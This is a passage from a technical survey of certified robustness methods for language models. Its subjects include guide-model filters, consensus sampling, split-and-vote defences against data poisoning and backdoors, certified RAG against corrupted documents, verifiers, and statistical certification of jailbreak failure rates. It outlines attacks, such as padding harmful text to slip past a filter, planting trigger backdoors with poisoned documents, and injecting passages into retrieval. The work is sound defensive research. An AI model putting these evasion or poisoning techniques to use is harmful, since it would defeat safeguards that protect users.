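They also consider a prompt that tells L to repeat a certain string and then explain how to build a bomb. If the guide assigns the string a very high probability, the string raises G(y) for the whole answer. They consider the attack difficult because the attacker sees only whether the system answers, and a guide that was never trained on text about bombs should assign the rest of the answer a very low probability.

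But averaging over the answer's length makes this easier than it sounds. Suppose k is 2 and the attacker gets L to write 180 tokens of routine medical text followed by 20 forbidden tokens. If L's log-probability exceeds the guide's by 1 bit per token on the medical part and 10 on the forbidden part, the average is (180 + 200)/200, or 1.9 bits. The filter accepts the answer, although it would have rejected the 20 forbidden tokens alone. The certificate for the 200-token text still holds, but the operator probably never thought to include that text in the forbidden sample.

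ε is the largest bound in a finite sample of texts, so it depends on which texts are included. For medical questions, Emde and colleagues removed ambiguous answers such as "10 million people every year", which could describe a disease, and focused on answers of at least ten tokens. Short answers tend to have the weakest bounds. For computing news, they reported the 99.99th percentile instead of the maximum, because meaningless repetitions of phrases such as "Nanaimo British Columbia" had the highest probabilities. Both choices are defensible, but an attacker can still try to elicit the texts they leave out.

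### Could it protect a general-purpose assistant?

A guide works by assigning low probability to everything outside its subject. But a general assistant's permitted material covers subjects as different as chemistry, crime fiction and tax law, and a guide trained on all of it would assign fairly high probability to many harmful texts.

Hiding the prompt from the guide causes a second problem, unrelated to harm. The more an answer depends on the prompt, the looser the certificate has to be for the filter to accept it. Suppose a user pastes in a letter and asks for a translation. L has the letter as input and may give each correct token a probability of 0.9. If the guide, without the letter, gives the names, dates and other details an average probability of 1/1,000, the difference is almost 10 bits per token, and the filter accepts the translation only if k is at least about 10. That threshold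 excludes very little, since even a guide that chose tokens uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would differ from L by less than 16 bits per token. Medical questions whose answers resemble the training data are close to the best case.

The guide could be conditioned on the prompt, as in the copyright work, but then the guarantee is only as strong as the guide's own resistance to jailbreaks. The guide's gaps in knowledge also carry over. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorization in language models, notes that if a safe model wasn't trained on a book and can't answer questions about its plot, a near access-free model can't answer them either. The bound also depends on the choice of safe model. *Randomization Techniques to Mitigate the Risk of Copyright Infringement* (2024) points out that a company with more resources could train a better safe model and claim a smaller k.

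*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) shows that a guide that reads the prompt can preserve much more of the large model's ability. The method adjusts each token as it is generated rather than rejecting finished answers. It mixes the probabilities of a large model with those of a small one trained only on openly licensed text, and moves towards the small model whenever the two differ by more than a budget allows. Unused budget from easy tokens carries forward to later ones.

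He et al. paired Llama 3.1 70B with a guide model of 1.8 billion parameters. At settings that closed at least 75% of the gap in copying between the two models, 53% of the factual claims in the generated biographies were correct, compared with 9% for the guide alone. Generation was about 1.1 times slower than with the large model alone. He et al. suggest using the same mechanism to enforce restrictions on subject or policy, but their experiments concern copying.

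Their main guarantee is also weaker than VALID's because it limits only the average difference, in bits, between the system and the guide over all answers to a prompt. Suppose the guide would write a passage with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. A system that copies the passage in 2% of its answers, and otherwise behaves exactly like the guide, differs from it by just under 20 bits on average, so a limit of 20 bits would allow this system. If the 20-bit limit applied to each output, the probability of copying the passage could be no higher than 2⁻⁹⁸⁰. In tests by He and colleagues, a version with this stricter kind of limit produced more fluent text for the same reduction in copying but got more facts wrong.

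### Agreement among several models

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) extends the copyright idea so that it bounds whole sets. It replaces the guide with several general models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. The program picks a model at random, generates an answer with it, and computes the probability of that answer under every model. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest values divided by the average of all of them. After R failed attempts, it abstains.

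In each attempt, the chance of returning a given answer is the average of its s smallest probabilities. That cannot exceed the average over the s safe models, whatever the other models do. Adding up over any set of unsafe answers and over R attempts gives

probability of an unsafe answer ≤ R × the average risk of the s safest models.

The bound has no factor that grows with the length of the text, and it doesn't require a list of unsafe answers. If two of three models each give an unsafe answer once in a billion times and the third always does, the risk over ten attempts is at most one in 100 million.

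The safe models must often give similar probabilities to the same answers, or the program abstains. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary language models may overlap very little in this way, and that the overlap can shrink exponentially as answers get longer. They tested the method on images, where one of three sources secretly encoded a credit card number in its pictures. The program returned none of the encoded pictures for 30 prompts, and by the fourth attempt it no longer abstained. But the two safe sources were the same model, so their overlap was complete. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes the original algorithm as not robust or practical enough for deployment, and proposes a version that uses the record of failed attempts to identify unsafe models.

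The inequality holds for every prompt, but the risk on its right-hand side depends on the prompt. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) likewise bounds the probability of harmful output for a given prompt. Kalai and colleagues expect their method to help more against backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in a model, than against jailbreaks. An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s of the k models, whereas some jailbreaks already work on many models at once. On such a jailbreak prompt, even the safest models have a high risk, so the bound allows the combined system to have a high risk too.

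## Can voting protect generation from corrupted training data or documents?

Consensus sampling works only if some of its models are safe, but models trained on the same data may all learn the same fault. An attacker can introduce such a fault through data poisoning, for instance by publishing web pages that a developer later collects as training text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. To plant a backdoor, they added documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. Adding 100 of these documents failed to create the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size, although they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples of a model complying with harmful requests after a trigger.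 The attack's success also depended on the number of bad examples and barely on their share of the data. A useful certificate therefore has to give the number of bad examples a system can withstand.

### One bad example, one vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into separate parts, trains one classifier on each, and returns the label with the most votes. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part using only the example's own content, so adding or removing one example affects only one part and at most one vote.

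The proof assumes the worst, which is that a single bad example gives the attacker full control of that part's model. Each vote that switches from the leader to the runner-up narrows the gap by two. If they have V₁ and V₂ votes, the label withstands r changes to the training set whenever

V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2r + 1.

Altering an example counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion, because the new content may belong to a different part.

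This certificate has no sampling error, but it holds only if the unaffected models vote exactly as they would have without the attack. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the examples and fix the random seeds before training. A language model that draws its tokens at random would also need fixed seeds when it answers.

Splitting the training data into more parts gives more votes, but each model learns from less data. At least half of the test images withstood more than 500 inserted training images on a set of handwritten digits, but only nine on CIFAR-10. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that this trade-off is unavoidable, because if accurate prediction takes n clean examples, a training set of N can tolerate only on the order of N/n bad ones. If the conjecture is right, split-and-vote is within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

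A second round of voting can widen the gap. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method in which all the models choose between the two leading labels, so models that first voted for other labels still affect the result. This also gives the attacker new options, such as getting a third label into the second round, and the certificate has to be based on the option that requires the fewest changes to the training data.

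### From a label to a sentence

A chatbot could treat each token as a label and have the models vote on it, but the certificate for each token assumes that all earlier tokens stay the same. If an attacker changes the first word of a laboratory instruction from "Add" to "Pipette", the models vote on the next word in a new context, and the certificate based on their votes after "Add" no longer applies.

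Ghitu and Wicker solve this by certifying the tokens in order. The models vote on the first token, add the winner to their contexts, and vote on the second. If the attacker has too few bad examples to change the first token, the second vote starts from the same text as it would without the attack. The same argument applies to each later token until a vote is too close to certify. A sequence is therefore only as robust as its weakest token. If the tokens of "2.3" withstand 8, 5 and 2 bad examples, the whole number withstands 2.

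This gives stability. For validity, the question is how many models an attacker must control to make one particular harmful token win. Suppose 20 models vote on what to mix with bleach:

| | Water | Vinegar | Ammonia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the attack | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| Four models switch from water to vinegar | 8 | 9 | 3 |
| Four models switch from water to ammonia | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| Five models switch from water to ammonia | 7 | 5 | 8 |

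Corrupting four models is enough to change the winner, but making ammonia win requires corrupting five. Targeted Partition Aggregation (TPA), an algorithm Ghitu and Wicker introduced in February 2026, computes the number needed to make a chosen target win. The attack that corrupts the fewest models takes votes from the leading option until it ties with the next, then takes votes from both, and continues this way until the target is ahead.

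The paper's formula appears to be wrong. For this vote it gives 8, which is ammonia's final vote count, including the 3 votes it already had. Subtracting those 3 gives the correct answer of 5.

To rule out a whole harmful sentence, the procedure assumes at each step that the model has already written the sentence up to that point, and computes how many bad examples would force the next token. Ghitu and Wicker again take the smallest number, which is more cautious than necessary because the attacker has to win every vote to get the sentence. If the tokens require 2, 7 and 3 bad examples, the smallest number is 2, but the sentence requires at least 7.

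### Phrases and several turns

Voting on every token is slow because all the models have to wait for each result. Instead, each model can write several tokens on its own before they all vote on the whole phrase. The same proofs apply, with phrases as the labels.

The drawback is that models agree less often on longer phrases. If each model independently has a 90% chance of writing the most common token at each step, about 12 of 20 models write the same 5-token phrase, but only two or three write the same 20 tokens. Ghitu and Wicker tested voting on 5-token phrases and found that, over the first ten tokens, the guarantees were similar to those for single tokens. Later phrases were more robust because many models had settled on a stock refusal by then.

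Voting can help an attacker when answers unaffected by the corruption vary in wording and split the vote. *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) tested an office assistant with one false entry in its stored memory. The assistant answered each question five times, each time using a random selection of entries. Answers based on the false entry repeated the same claim, while the others varied in wording, so a vote on exact text chose the false claim in 14 of 15 scenarios. Counting the same answers by a judge's verdict reduced this to 2 of 15, although the rate rose to 38% over 450 trials.

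For conversations, Ghitu and Wicker count an attack as successful only if the harmful output persists in every turn, for example after the user asks "Are you sure?" The guarantee therefore does not protect a user who acts on a harmful first answer, for example by mixing chemicals. The attacker must choose one set of models to corrupt for all the prompts, and the best set for one prompt may be a poor choice for another. An optimization program searches for the set with which the attack succeeds on the most prompts. The result guarantees that a certain share of the prompts is safe, but does not identify which ones. The experiments used batches of 100 test prompts.

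### Results for tool calls and preference training

In the largest test, Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 examples of tool use into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a small open model, OLMo-2-1B, on each. The models voted on which of 150 tools to call and chose correctly 67% of the time, compared with 40% without fine-tuning. The median radius was 249, meaning that for a typical request an attacker would have to corrupt at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to cause a different valid call. Running the models one after another on a single graphics card took 150 seconds per request, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made this about six times faster, but lowered accuracy to 54% and the median radius to 163.

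The median is hard to interpret if the software used the printed formula. Suppose 300 models choose one tool, 198 choose another, and two choose something else. An attacker can reverse the result by corrupting 52 models, but the formula gives 249. The reported median could therefore mean that the models were almost unanimous, or only that nearly all the votes went to two tools.

The other experiments used preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers with the better one marked. Ghitu and Wicker trained 20 copies of each of three models. The table gives the average number of tokens covered, with the run-off vote for stability and TPA for validity:

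| Model | Changes to the training data | Tokens certified as unchanged | Tokens covered against a specified harmful answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-1B | 1 | 8.1 | 20.8 |
| OLMo-1B | 5 | 3.7 | 19.3 |
| OLMo-1B | 9 | 0.8 | 9.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1 | 8.3 | 20.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5 | 3.2 | 18.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9 | 0.8 | 8.2 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 1 | 8.0 | 25.4 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 5 | 4.5 | 21.8 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 9 | 1.3 | 8.6 |

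The stability column counts an unbroken run of fixed tokens. The paper defines the validity column as the last position at which the attacker cannot force the next harmful token, so some earlier tokens may be easier to force.

With 20 models, an ordinary vote withstands nine changes only if it is unanimous. The vote was unanimous on the first token of 46% of OLMo's answers and 10% of Gemma's. With the run-off, the first token withstood nine changes in 62% of OLMo's answers and 42% of Gemma's.

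The figures for batches of prompts look too high. For Gemma with nine changes, the share of prompts on which an attacker cannot force the first harmful token rises from 26% to 95.5%. But on 34% of the prompts, corrupting seven well-chosen models forces that token, and corrupting nine models picked at random would also do so roughly four times in five. Some set of nine must therefore force the token on at least a quarter of all the prompts, which leaves fewer than 75% certified. The optimization program as printed would explain the discrepancy, because it lets the attacker corrupt only models that already vote for the harmful token, which gains the attacker nothing. The accompanying proof states the rule correctly, so this may be a misprint, but the batch figures need checking.

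Ghitu and Wicker also attacked the voting system. They altered about 10% of the preference data so that the phrase "What do you think?" would make a model mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla. For OLMo, the attack's success rate fell from 48.9% with a single model to 5.7% with the vote. No certificate applies, because with so many bad examples nearly every part of the data contains some. Each of the 20 models also trained for only 250 steps, compared with 5,000 for the single model, so they may have learned less from the data, including the backdoor.

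### Attacks that the training vote does not cover

A validity certificate covers one exact string, so each paraphrase needs its own certificate. The paraphrase that an attacker can most easily force the model to output determines how safe the system is.

The guarantee also covers only the fine-tuning data. All 500 tool-calling models started from the same pretrained model, so poisoned documents in its pretraining data could affect every vote. Pretraining 500 separate models would avoid this but would be enormously expensive.

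According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), split-and-vote also protects against triggered backdoors, as long as the trigger does nothing without poisoned training data. Ghitu and Wicker list triggered backdoors as an open problem. Both positions make sense because each certificate covers only one prompt. An operator can certify a prompt that contains the trigger, but a certificate for the same prompt without the trigger doesn't cover the version with it.

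Jailbreaks don't require any change to the training data. If a jailbreak works on all 20 models, they vote unanimously for the harmful answer, and that answer gets the largest possible stability radius.

### Voting over retrieved documents

Many chatbots search for documents and add them to the prompt before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). An attacker who controls one of the documents can insert a false claim or an instruction to the model. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, defend against this with RobustRAG. RobustRAG has the model answer from each passage separately, so one bad passage out of ten can corrupt only one of the ten answers. The threat model allows the attacker to write anything in a limited number of passages and to know every detail of the system.

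The answers still have to be combined, but an exact-text vote would count "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" as different answers. RobustRAG's first method extracts the keywords from each answer, keeps those that appear in enough answers, and has the model write a final answer from only those keywords.

Suppose a keyword must appear in at least two answers to be kept, and the attacker controls one passage. If "Everest" appears in three clean answers, it is always kept. If "Fuji" appears in none, it is always dropped, because the attacker can add it to only one answer. A keyword that appears in exactly one clean answer is kept only if the attacker repeats it. The certification program tries every combination of these undecided keywords, generates the final answer for each, and records the worst result. If there are more than about 15 undecided keywords, the program abstains.

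The second method works token by token. For each possible next token, it adds up the probabilities the model assigns it given each passage separately. Since no probability exceeds 1, a single bad passage can change the gap between two tokens by at most 1. For short answers, a token is safe from one bad passage if it leads by more than 1 among the clean passages.

For longer texts, the system follows the documents only when the leading token is ahead by more than a threshold η. Otherwise it uses the token the model would write without any documents, which the attacker cannot influence. With η = 4 and one bad passage, a lead above 5 among the clean passages always produces the documents' token, and a lead between 0 and 3 always produces the no-document token. If the lead is between 3 and 5, the attacker can choose between the two tokens. The certification program then continues the text separately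 with each one, to account for its effect on later tokens. This produces a tree of all the answers an attacker could cause, and the guarantee is the score of the worst one.

Xiang and colleagues tested this with ten passages, one of them corrupted. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the two question sets and a judge's score out of 100 for biographies:

| Model and task | No documents | Keyword method, no attack | Keyword method, certified | Token method, certified |
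| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B, news questions | 8 | 71 | 38 | 37 |
| Mistral 7B, general questions | 30 | 61 | 26 | 29 |
| Mistral 7B, biographies | 59.4 | 64.8 | 46.6 | 51.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, news questions | 2 | 64 | 34 | 31 |
| Llama 2 7B, general questions | 10 | 56 | 31 | 36 |
| Llama 2 7B, biographies | 19.6 | 62.2 | 46.4 | 41.6 |

A model that reads no documents cannot be misled by them, so its score in the "no documents" column is also a guarantee. For Mistral on general questions and biographies, that score is higher than either certified result, although documents still help when nobody attacks. For Mistral on news questions, and for Llama 2 on all tasks, the certificate guarantees a much higher score than the model achieves from memory.

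Mistral with the keyword method still answered 72% of the news questions correctly under two known attacks, so those attacks were far from the worst case that the certificate covers. Certified accuracy falls to zero when half of the passages are corrupted. Reading passages separately also makes it hard to answer questions that require combining facts from several of them.

### Better answers, weaker guarantees

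Later systems keep more of the information in the documents but prove less about the answer. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also gets a separate answer from each document, then uses a language program to check every pair of answers for contradictions. It keeps the largest set of documents whose answers do not contradict each other, prefers higher-ranked documents in a tie, and gives the whole set to the model. With GPT-4o-mini, its biographies scored 80.1 without an attack and at least 77.9 with one malicious document at the top or bottom of the list. RobustRAG's keyword method scored about 61 in the same tests.

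The theorem concerns which documents the system selects. It assumes that at most a fifth of the documents are malicious and that the contradiction checker makes few mistakes. With two malicious documents out of ten, the checker may report false contradictions in up to about 6% of harmless pairs, and at that limit it may miss about 14% of real contradictions. Even then, the theorem guarantees only that the failure probability shrinks as the number of documents grows, and it gives no figure for ten documents. Overall, the checker was about 91% accurate on standard tests and 70% accurate on deliberately difficult ones. A malicious document that adds an advertisement without contradicting anything could pass the check.

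*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applies center smoothing to the embeddings of many small combinations of retrieved texts, and gives the model a weighted average of the texts in the central combination. Most combinations must be free of poisoned texts, which is true of pairs drawn from ten texts if at most two are poisoned. The theorem limits how far the center can move, but not how the answer changes. In one test with a fifth of the texts poisoned, 71% of the answers were correct and 1% of the attacks succeeded. *RAGSentinel* (2026) instead filters out documents whose internal representations look unusual. Its guarantee requires most of the documents to be clean, and the method assumes that the attacker cannot access the model that computes the representations.

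An assistant's stored memory is harder to protect, because ordinary users can add to it. Sharma's system rejects any entry without a valid cryptographic signature, which stops someone who writes directly to the database but not a legitimate user who gets the assistant to save a false claim. Random selection limits the influence of such a claim. If the system draws 5 of 20 entries for each of five answers, one false entry has a 1/4 chance of appearing in each draw and a 10.4% chance of appearing in at least three of the five, which is the certified limit on the attack's success rate. The measured rate was 8.0%. With three false entries, the limit rises to 68%.

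The certificate also relies on a judge to label each answer as correct, malicious or neither. To recognize a plausible but false company policy, the judge would need access to the real one, and the assistant could then use that same source instead of its memory.

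## What can be certified without noise or voting?

Smoothing and split-and-vote combine many runs or many models into a new system, and their guarantees cover only that system. Several other methods need neither noise nor voting, and they differ mainly in which inputs they cover: every input near a given one, a single prompt, prompts drawn at random, or all prompts.

### Passing bounds through the layers

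One method analyses the network's internals. It starts with a whole region of inputs and works out, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value that each neuron can take. Suppose a neuron computes 2a − 3b, where a lies between 1 and 2 and b lies between 0 and 1. Because b has a negative weight, the neuron's highest value is 4, at a = 2 and b = 0, and its lowest is −1, at a = 1 and b = 1. According to *Faith* (2022), the proof succeeds if the lowest possible score of the correct label is above the highest possible score of every other label. The proof involves no sampling, so it has no confidence level.

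The bounds get looser with depth. If two neurons both copy an input between 0 and 1 and a third subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0. A program that tracks only the two ranges has to allow anything from −1 to 1, and this slack grows from layer to layer. According to *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the leading verifiers lose so much precision on larger models that their results are inconclusive.

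Verifiers can track how neurons depend on each other, but this takes a lot of computation. In a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, every position in a text can affect every other. The computation required by the basic method in *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) therefore grows with the square of the text's length. The paper reduces the computation by also passing bounds forwards through the network. *Faith* reports that verification typically takes seconds per input, while running the model takes milliseconds.

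The models are still small. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) works at the scale of BERT-tiny and GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It also proves something narrower than a safe answer, namely how individual attention heads behave. (These are the components that determine which other tokens the model draws on at each position.)

### Regions that contain few sentences

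A network receives each token as a vector of numbers, so the region the proof covers is a set of vectors. The proof is useful only to the extent that those vectors match the texts an attacker could write.

The match is good when the region comes from a list of permitted replacements. The survey by Huang and colleagues describes an early method for text classifiers that bounds the effect of a fixed set of word substitutions. If each word in a 20-word sentence has five permitted substitutes, one calculation can cover all 6²⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁵, versions of the sentence. This method lets every word change, unlike the word-level certificates of Chen and colleagues, which allow any replacement but only for about two tokens. However, each word can change only to one on its list, and an attacker has no reason to keep to the lists.

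Other verifiers use a ball around the sentence's vector, as image verifiers do. In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) point out that almost none of the vectors in such a ball represent an actual sentence. Small balls are easier to verify but contain fewer sentences, and some contain only the original.

One example is a chatbot that must recognize when a user asks whether it is human, as proposed laws would require. Suppose a verifier proves that every vector near the vector for "are you one?" (meaning a human) gets the label "identity question". The language model Vicuna rephrased one such message as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which doesn't ask about identity. If the rephrased message's vector lies in the verified region, the proof guarantees that it gets the wrong label.

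Casadio and colleagues get better regions by generating variations of a sentence and drawing a box around their vectors, with the box rotated to fit closely. These boxes were easier to verify than balls and contained more unseen sentences with the same meaning. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* found something similar with three sets of five paraphrases. With balls of radius 0.002, the bounds for two attention heads in BERT-tiny were so loose that the heads looked identical, while regions shaped around the paraphrases gave bounds that distinguished them. But no shape solves the problem of the misleading rephrasing, because the program that writes the variations can change the meaning.

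### Following every likely answer to one prompt

Verifiers of this kind are also designed for networks that give one fixed output for each input, whereas a chatbot draws its tokens at random. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses the token probabilities instead of the network's internals. Given one prompt and one rule, it computes lower and upper bounds on the probability that the answer obeys the rule. The rule can be any program that always gives the same verdict on the same answer, such as a string search or a classifier.

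The program repeatedly takes the most probable unprocessed text. If the text is unfinished, one run of the model gives the probability of every possible next token. If it is finished, the program checks whether it obeys the rule. The lower bound is the total probability of the finished answers that obey the rule, and the upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of those that break it.

Suppose the prompt asks for someone's private email address, and treat each phrase as one token. The model begins with "I" with probability 0.7, with the person's name with probability 0.2, and with something else otherwise. After "I", it completes a refusal 90% of the time, so these refusals have a total probability of 0.63. After the name, it completes the address 95% of the time, for a probability of 0.19. The remaining 0.18 belongs to texts that the program has not followed to the end, so the probability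 of an answer without the address is between 0.63 and 0.81.

Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if the probability of obeying the rule is below 0.9, so this prompt is already proved risky. They also prove that no other order of exploration settles everything above a given probability in fewer runs of the model.

BEAVER was tested on five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, using 300 prompts each for leaked email addresses, insecure code and toxic text. On toxic text, it proved 279 prompts risky for Llama 3.3 70B, while a verifier that sampled answers at random and added up their probabilities proved 34. Across the five models, BEAVER found 7.6 times as many risky prompts as the sampling verifier for toxic text and 1.2 times as many for insecure code. Each prompt took about two minutes.

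Much of BEAVER's advantage on toxic text probably comes from how the rule defines toxicity. An answer counts as toxic if any opening part of it is toxic, so BEAVER can classify all continuations of a toxic opening as toxic at once, while the sampling verifier has to collect complete answers one by one.

Ordinary statistics would also do much better than that verifier. The budget of 2,500 model runs is enough to generate 78 answers of 32 tokens each. If 20 of those answers were toxic, a confidence interval would put the prompt below the 0.9 threshold with more than 99.9% confidence. BEAVER removes the remaining statistical doubt, which matters most when the probability is close to the threshold.

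The guarantee applies only to the exact prompt, so changing one word requires a new calculation. It also assumes the model samples from its unmodified probabilities, but many deployed systems do not. Answers were limited to 16 tokens for email addresses and 32 for the other two tasks. Longer answers are judged only up to the limit, so the guarantee does not cover harm that begins after it. The number of likely texts grows quickly with length, and Wadhwa and colleagues name longer answers as the next step.

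The BEAVER paper also applies its method to models that write out their reasoning before answering. The method samples the reasoning and bounds only the answer that follows. In some cases, the reasoning contained draft code that passed the security rule. BEAVER still proved the final answer risky in 22% of those cases for one model and 49% for the other, so checking only the reasoning would have missed the risk.

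### Allowing only certain outputs

An operator can also enforce a rule while the model writes, using constrained decoding. At each step, the software works out which tokens could still lead to a permitted output, sets the probability of all others to zero, and rescales the rest. The permitted outputs might be a short list of actions or all texts that follow a grammar, such as valid database queries.

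If the software is correct, no prompt, including any jailbreak, can produce an output outside the permitted set, even if an attacker trained the model. This guarantee is the easiest in the field to prove, but it concerns only the form of the output. An attacker may still be able to make an email assistant that is limited to "read", "archive" and "delete" write "delete" at the wrong moment.

Restricting a model to a list of allowed outputs can make a harmful output more likely. Suppose an attacker asks the assistant to delete a message, and the model refuses with probability 0.97, writes "delete" with probability 0.02 and writes "archive" with probability 0.01. If the list contains only "delete" and "archive", rescaling their probabilities to sum to one raises the probability of "delete" to two thirds. A safe list therefore needs an option to do nothing, and the guarantee is useful only if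 every item on the list is acceptable whenever the model might choose it.

Wadhwa and colleagues add that such a constraint does not protect a model whose weights are public, because anyone who downloads it can run it without the constraint.

### Random prompts from a stated distribution

Isha Chaudhary, Gagandeep Singh and their colleagues at the University of Illinois certify a model's failure rate on random prompts rather than its behavior on every prompt. They write a program that generates random prompts, draw a sample, have a judge label the answers, and compute a confidence interval for the failure rate. They use the Clopper–Pearson method, as in randomized smoothing, but here the interval itself is the certificate.

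The method needs no access to the model's internals, but it needs independent samples from a fixed distribution, and designing that distribution is most of the work. In Chaudhary, Jain and Singh (2026), *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models*, a program picks connected facts from a database, turns them into a question with a supporting text, and adds distracting passages and synonyms. The group introduced this approach in *Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs* (2024).

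Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues test for bias with pairs of prompts that differ only in the gender or race they mention. They put the same random text in front of both prompts and check whether the answers treat the two groups differently. One method of generating this text takes a well-known jailbreak, mixes in instructions from other jailbreaks, and replaces a few tokens at random. GPT-4's answers about professions were unbiased 99.8% of the time with no added text and 99.9% with the original jailbreak. With the random mixtures, the lower and upper bounds on the probability of an unbiased answer averaged 80% and 96%. For the small model Mistral 7B, they averaged 22% and 42%.

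Each certificate used 50 samples and 95% confidence, so the highest possible lower bound was 93%, even if all 50 answers were unbiased. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a thousand would take about 3,700 samples with no failures. The bias detector used for the profession prompts agreed with people in 76% of cases, and the intervals don't account for its errors.

Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, extend this to conversations. For each dangerous request they generated 100 less harmful questions on related subjects and linked those with similar meanings. A random walk along the links produces a coherent conversation. Another version moves closer to the dangerous request after each answer and backs away after each refusal. GPT-4o judged whether any answer gave away the dangerous information. These are the median 95% intervals for cybercrime requests,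 as percentages of conversations:

| Model | Unrelated order, one question in five with a jailbreak | Random walk | Adapts to refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5 | 47.2–75.3 | 54.3–81.3 |
| Mistral Large | 65.2–89.2 | 40.3–69.1 | 56.5–83.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.4–66.3 | 26.4–54.8 | 39.3–68.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4 | 22.9–50.8 | 31.8–60.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5 | 12.3–37.1 | 19.5–46.7 |
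| Nova Premier | 0.0–7.1 | 0.1–10.6 | 0.0–7.1 |

The jailbreak text was the most effective method against DeepSeek-R1 and the least effective against Claude Sonnet 4. A model's failure rate therefore depends heavily on the method used, and a developer who tested only with the jailbreak text would find a much lower failure rate for Claude than one who used the other methods.

*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tries to derive a bound for a whole conversation from bounds for single turns. Multiplying the single-turn bounds gives a weak guarantee, since a model that is safe with probability 95% at each turn is guaranteed only a 60% chance of staying safe through ten turns. The paper gets tighter bounds by dividing conversations into regions of embedding space and bounding the risk within and between regions. This method again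 relies on embeddings to represent meaning.

### Why an attacker can ignore the distribution

With 100 questions, there are about nine billion possible conversations of five different questions. Suppose one in a million of them gets a harmful answer. A sample of 50 would almost certainly contain none of these, and the certificate would correctly bound the failure rate between 0% and 7.1%. But about 9,000 harmful conversations would still exist, and an attacker who finds one can use it repeatedly. The attacker can also ask questions that the generator never produces.

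Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues say that their certificates describe average behaviour, because there is no proof that their random prefixes are the worst ones. They and their co-workers argue that average behaviour is the right thing to measure. Wang and colleagues think that some conversation can break any language model, so asking whether one exists does not help to compare models. *Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of the bias paper, calls checking all inputs futile and objects that a smoothed model takes far more computation to run than the one people use.

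Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) go further in *Lumos*, which introduces a programming language for writing prompt generators, and dismiss small neighbourhoods and word lists as "toy specifications". The criticism has considerable merit. Few attackers stop at the two token replacements that a word-level certificate covers, and a reader who sees only the word "certified" may take it for protection against jailbreaks. A certificate with a stated distribution can cover prompts hundreds of words long, and anyone can read the generator and judge whether its prompts resemble actual use.

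*Lumos* overstates the case by calling such statistics "the strongest attainable guarantees for real-world deployments". Erase-and-check's guarantee holds for every attack in its perturbation set, and VALID's holds for every prompt, although what they guarantee is narrower.

A high lower bound on the failure rate means that an attacker can use the generator directly. For example, anyone who runs the generator for cybercrime conversations will succeed against DeepSeek-R1 most of the time. A low upper bound applies only to people who behave like the generator. It is useful for failures that nobody is trying to cause, such as a medical chatbot misreading a document, but provides little assurance against deliberate attacks.

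### Proofs about the software around the model

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) certifies the steps an application takes with a model's output, such as comparing it with documents or carrying out an action. It does not try to prove anything about the model itself. These steps are ordinary computations, and Koomullil writes their specifications in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. The application issues a certificate with each answer, and an auditor can recheck the certificate without access to the model.

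Lean can also list everything a proof assumes without proof. Koomullil sorts these assumptions into four groups: the basic axioms of Lean, standard theorems that nobody has yet put into Lean in the required form, assumptions about cryptography, and judgements by people or machine-learning models. Only the last group cannot shrink as the libraries improve. It has five members:

- A program correctly sorts rewordings into those that keep the meaning and those that change it.
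- A model correctly decides whether a passage supports a claim, contradicts it or does neither.
- A model splits an answer into separate claims without losing anything.
- The confidence given for each reasoning step is no higher than the real chance that the step is correct.
- Repeated samples from the model are independent.

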